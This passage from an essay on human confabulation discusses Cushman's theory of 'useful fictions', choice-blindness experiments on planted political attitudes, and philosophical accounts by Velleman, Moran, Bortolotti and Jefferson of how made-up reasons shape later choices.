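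Cushman answers that people's behaviour contains information that their conscious reasoning lacks. Much behaviour comes from instincts, habits and social norms, which usually serve a purpose even if the person never worked it out. Evolution shaped the instincts, past rewards shaped the habits, and cultures tended to keep the norms that served them well. Making up a reason puts that information into a form that reasoning can use. Cushman calls the result a useful fiction, which is false about why the person acted but often true about the world.

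In one of his examples, a woman who knows nothing about snakes recoils from one by instinct. Trying to make sense of this, she concludes that snakes are dangerous. That belief didn't make her recoil, but it is correct for many snakes, and with it she can do things she couldn't do by instinct alone, such as warn a child or check her boots before putting them on.

Cushman compares this to Bayesian inference, in which the probability of a belief, given an act, is proportional to how likely the act would be if the person held the belief, multiplied by how plausible the belief was beforehand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the woman is at first 30% confident that snakes are dangerous. She thinks she would recoil 90% of the time if she believed this, and 20% of the time if she didn't. Multiplying gives 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for "dangerous" and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for "harmless". Her confidence should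 therefore rise to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 66%.

She reasons as if a belief made her recoil, but she would have recoiled whatever she believed. She ends up closer to the truth only because her instinct happens to suit the danger.

In a commentary published with Cushman's article, Kyle Stanford, Ashley Thomas and Barbara Sarnecka point out a serious difficulty. They imagine someone whose hidden impulses lead him to walk his dog along the road instead of the river. He decides that he must be afraid of the river route. The next day, the same impulses and his new fear both lead him to avoid the river again. If he keeps explaining his behaviour in this way, he will end up terrified of the river without having learnt anything new about it.

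The same thing happens to the woman with the snakes. If she treats each recoil as fresh evidence, her confidence rises from 66% to 90% after the second snake and to over 97% after the third, although all three recoils came from one instinct. To avoid this, she would have to recognise their common source. Cushman expects people to discount behaviour they can explain as a mistake, such as jumping away from a rubber snake. But they can discount an influence only if they know about it, and people often make up reasons because they don't.

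### Coming to agree with a false record

Cushman's theory is right only if people adopt the reasons they make up rather than just recite them. Researchers can test this by giving people a false record of what they chose and seeing whether their preferences later shift towards it.

Cushman describes a 2010 experiment by Tali Sharot and colleagues. People rated how happy they would be to visit holiday destinations, on a scale from 1 to 6. They then picked between two nonsense words, which supposedly hid the names of two places they had rated equally, such as Greece and Thailand. The experimenters told them which place they had "chosen", but had assigned it at random. Afterwards, people rated that place about 0.07 points higher than before.

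In older experiments, people chose between two things they valued about equally, such as a toaster and a radio, and then rated the one they chose more highly. Some of them may have slightly preferred it all along. In Sharot's experiment, the "choice" was assigned at random, so no earlier preference could have produced it.

But the effect was tiny. In other commentaries, Tom Stafford points out that it was about 1% of the scale, and Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer say that ratings of 5.00 and 5.08 express almost the same attitude. They also note that nobody recorded whether the participants had made up any beliefs or desires to explain their choice. Cushman replies that people *should* learn little from such an odd choice, whereas someone in a travel agency who feels strongly drawn to Greece has better reason to think the feeling reflects something worth knowing. That is reasonable, but it means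 the cleanest experiment on his theory offers it little support.

The choice-blindness experiments, in which researchers secretly swap what people chose, seem to produce larger changes. Philip Pärnamets, Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, who belong to the group that invented the method, write in their commentary that people's later choices can shift markedly after they accept a swapped choice and give reasons for it. They cite a 2014 study of preferences by Johansson and colleagues, as well as later work on politics.

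Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) report two of the political experiments in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. In the first, 140 people gave their opinions on prominent political issues, and the researchers used the choice-blindness method to give them false beliefs about what they had said. They conclude that such beliefs, together with the reasons people make up for them, can lead to lasting changes in political attitudes. An earlier conference paper, *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses*, describes an experiment in which the changes were still present in a second session about a week later. They were clearest among people who had been free to justify the false answers at length. In his doctoral thesis, *The malleability of political attitudes*, Strandberg also considers this kind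 of reasoning an important part of how the changes come about.

This fits the idea that people talk themselves into a view by defending it. But someone who spends longer defending an answer will probably also remember it better, and a week later she may repeat what she thinks she said. The people who accept a false answer also probably had no firm opinion to begin with.

Not everyone who accepts a false choice adopts it. According to Pärnamets and his colleagues, some participants argue for the swapped option and later return to their original one, apparently ignoring their own arguments. Others accept the swap but say they have no idea why they made that choice. On Cushman's theory, it is unclear whether this second group is missing something useful or is the only one reasoning well.

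### Living up to the story

If people do adopt their own explanations, the explanations may affect what they do next. The philosopher David Velleman bases an account of the self on this idea in his essay "The Self as Narrator". He is answering Dennett, who compares the self to a fictional character, the hero of the stories a person's brain produces. Velleman agrees that people invent themselves to some extent, but he thinks the character is real because the person telling the story also tries to act it out.

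His explanation is that people want to understand what they are doing, which is easier when they do what they expect of themselves. As Jefferson describes his view, a person acts in keeping with her self-image partly to know what she is going to do. So when Anna is tired next Friday and a bleak drama comes first in the menu, she may pass over it because she thinks of herself as someone who watches light films after a long week. If a colleague asks about that later choice, "I wanted something light" will be true.

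Jefferson cites evidence from two studies of children. In a 1975 study, telling children that they were tidy made them tidier than telling them that tidiness was important. In a 1984 study, children behaved more generously after adults had called them generous. But as Jefferson notes, the children may have wanted to keep the adults' good opinion, which is a different motive from wanting to make sense of themselves.

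Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier develop this alternative in their commentary on Cushman. They think people make up reasons mainly to protect their reputations. Someone who gives a reason for what she did implies that she will go on acting on it, and others will think less of her if she doesn't. This would explain why people stick to their stories even if they have no need to understand themselves.

The difference affects whether the new reason is Anna's own. If she picks a light film only so that her colleague won't catch her out, she is acting on a wish to seem consistent, and the film's lightness matters to her only because it helps her seem so. Velleman needs the stronger claim that the story changes what she sees as a reason to watch a film. A person could have both motives at once, and the experiments with children can't separate them.

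Velleman's view partly resembles Nozick's suggestion that deciding gives reasons a weight that later decisions follow. But on Velleman's view, a story that Anna tells *after* deciding can have this effect, even if the story is false. The story can't change why she made the original decision, though. However many light films Anna watches from now on, the menu will still be the reason she watched the first one.

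### Making up one's mind

When Anna's colleague asks whether she wants to see the comedy again, she can answer in two ways. She can look for evidence about herself, such as never having watched a film twice. Or she can think about the film and whether it is worth another evening. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), the philosopher Richard Moran treats this as the difference between reporting an attitude and making up one's mind. A flatmate could work out from the evidence what Anna is likely to want, but only Anna can settle what she wants by considering the film.

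Moran holds that people have a special authority over their attitudes because they can form them by weighing reasons, not because they observe their own minds especially well. This offers a reply to psychologists who say that people are poor observers of themselves. If Anna is deciding what to think of the comedy, she isn't observing her opinion of it, so she can't be observing that opinion poorly.

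But her colleague originally asked about the past. Anna can decide now whether lightness is a good reason to choose a film, but she can't decide now that it *was* her reason. If she answers as though she could, she has confused deciding on a reason with reporting one, and people may often confabulate this way.

Bortolotti's blog post *Authoring choices and constructing the self* compares Moran's view with the work of the psychologist Timothy Wilson, who found that giving reasons for an attitude can make it less stable and leave people knowing themselves less well. Bortolotti thinks both can be right, because people who give reasons are open to bias and ordinary mistakes in reasoning but also gain some control over their attitudes. On her account, the shoppers who praised one of several identical pairs became authors of their choice by giving a reason, even a confabulated one, in the sense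 that they knew the choice as theirs through what they took to be their best reason for it.

That is a rather weak kind of authorship, since a shopper who answers "I've no idea, I just took one" also knows that the choice was hers. Bortolotti's better argument is that giving a reason connects a person's attitude to her other attitudes and lets her revise it. Others can correct the shopper's reason only if she gives one. If she says she chose her pair for its softness, someone can ask her to feel the others, and she may change her mind.

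In her paper on everyday confabulation, Bortolotti weighs its drawbacks against its benefits. She doesn't think confabulators must be wrong about what their attitudes and choices *are*. The main drawback is that one badly supported explanation leads to further badly supported beliefs. She imagines a company director who hires Tim over Arya and says he was more confident and had more relevant experience, when Arya did just as well and had just as much experience. The director then has false beliefs about both candidates as well as about her own decision.

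Explaining their choices helps people see themselves as competent and fairly coherent. Bortolotti cites evidence that people who see themselves this way are better at gathering and using information, and pursue their goals more persistently. An accurate explanation might not have this effect. People are unlikely to be encouraged by learning that they chose a pair of stockings because it was on the right. People who confabulate usually can't give the accurate explanation, so their only alternative is to admit they don't know.

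This is a good reason not to treat confabulation as only a defect, but the benefits depend on how people feel about their decisions. The director's confidence might help her at work even if her choice of Tim came entirely from a prejudice she would reject.

### A choice planted by someone else

If people can make a choice their own by explaining it and living up to the explanation, they should be able to do the same with a choice that somebody else invented. Suppose Anna says in a survey that she opposes a charge for driving in the city centre. A researcher secretly reverses her answer, and when he asks her to explain it, she says that the charge would clean up the air. A week later she still supports the charge, and a month later she votes for it in a referendum. She has made up a reason, adopted it and acted on it, as Cushman and Velleman describe, but her support began with the researcher's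 deception.

One answer is that a person can take ownership only of a choice she made. This is clearly right about the survey, because Anna never said that she supported the charge, and nothing she says later can change that. But it doesn't settle the harder question about her vote, because she did cast it, and did so for the sake of cleaner air.

Another test is whether she would keep her reason if she learnt where it came from. Warren Tierney and Eric Uhlmann use a similar test in their commentary on Cushman. They cite a study in which people with negative automatic associations about overweight people were more likely to favour charging overweight employees higher insurance premiums. The participants defended this as cost-effective, not as a judgement about weight. Tierney and Uhlmann think that if these people knew their bias had influenced them, they would be more likely to try to correct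 for it than to welcome it.

In the snake example, if a friend had yanked the woman backwards, she would have moved whatever she believed about snakes, so her movement would be no evidence that they were dangerous. On learning about the friend, she should go back to being 30% confident. Likewise, once Anna learns about the trick, she should stop thinking "I said I was in favour, so I must have had my reasons." But her argument about the air doesn't depend on who altered the survey. If she still finds it convincing, it is hard to see why her support would belong to the researcher.

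The trouble with this test is that the person who takes it has already changed. A month ago, Anna would have rejected the planted opinion immediately. She may keep it now only because she has grown used to defending it. But ordinary persuasion changes people too, and we usually still consider someone's vote her own if a friend talked her into it. The friend at least made his case openly, so that she could disagree. On the other hand, Anna came up with her arguments herself, since the researcher gave her none.

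The Lund researchers explained the swaps to participants after their political study ended. If they had then asked for people's opinions again, they could have seen how many participants kept the planted ones. Someone who immediately dropped a planted opinion would probably have based it on the false record. Keeping it would be better evidence that the person had made it her own, though some people might do so just to avoid looking gullible.

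It also matters whether the person's decision or opinion has come to depend on the reason. In an example from Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel's commentary, a cashier mistakenly gives Dana 20 dollars in change instead of one. Dana tells herself that he sold her a damp newspaper last week, so they are even, and she keeps the money. If someone showed her that the newspaper had been dry, she would find another excuse. The newspaper isn't why she keeps the money, and citing it protects her real reason from criticism. Anna is in a better position if she would withdraw her support on learning that the charge wouldn't improve the air, because her opinion now depends on her reason, even though she may have originally made it up.

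It seems fair to call Anna's vote her own if she would both keep her reason after learning about the trick and change her mind if the reason turned out to be false. Doris, who thinks people often discover what they value by talking to others, could probably accept this. Harris would object that Anna didn't choose which arguments occurred to her when the researcher asked, or how convincing she found them. But the same is true of opinions that nobody planted, so it gives him no special reason to deny that this one is hers.

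### When the story is a bad one

A reason can become someone's own even if it isn't a good one. Jefferson examines what happens when people confabulate moral reasons, starting from Jesse Summers's example of a man who gives money to a beggar out of fear but believes he did it because one should help people in need. When the man passes another beggar, he will feel some pressure to give again or to find a difference between the two cases, so his false explanation may make him more generous.

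Jefferson shows that the same pressure can work in the other direction. In her example, someone hurries past a beggar in icy rain and then sees a friend stop to give him money. Embarrassed, she tells herself that he would only have spent it on drugs. If she had admitted that she was cold and didn't want to dig out her wallet, she might have given something the next time. Instead, she now has a principle against giving. Jefferson argues that the effect on her future conduct depends on whether the principle is good, not on whether it accurately explains what she did.

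Small excuses can also build on one another. Jefferson mentions a consultant who at first overcharges his clients by so little that he hardly sees it as a moral question. Once he is used to that amount, a slightly larger one doesn't seem very different, and the sums keep growing. On Velleman's account, he would be turning into the kind of person who overcharges clients, and his dishonesty would be more his own than it was when he sent the first bill.

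Jefferson expects the effects to be strongest when people are trying to justify their actions as well as explain them. Someone who refuses to lend a friend money might wrongly conclude that she was envious, when she was really worried about her own finances. She has confabulated, but since she doesn't approve of envy, she will feel no pressure to act on it again.

An accurate explanation can do harm too. A man who failed to stand up to a bully might say, truthfully, that he is a bit of a coward. Jefferson thinks this could make him less likely to try next time, because people don't feel obliged to do what they believe they can't. A more flattering explanation might allow him to become braver, even though it would be wrong about why he kept quiet.
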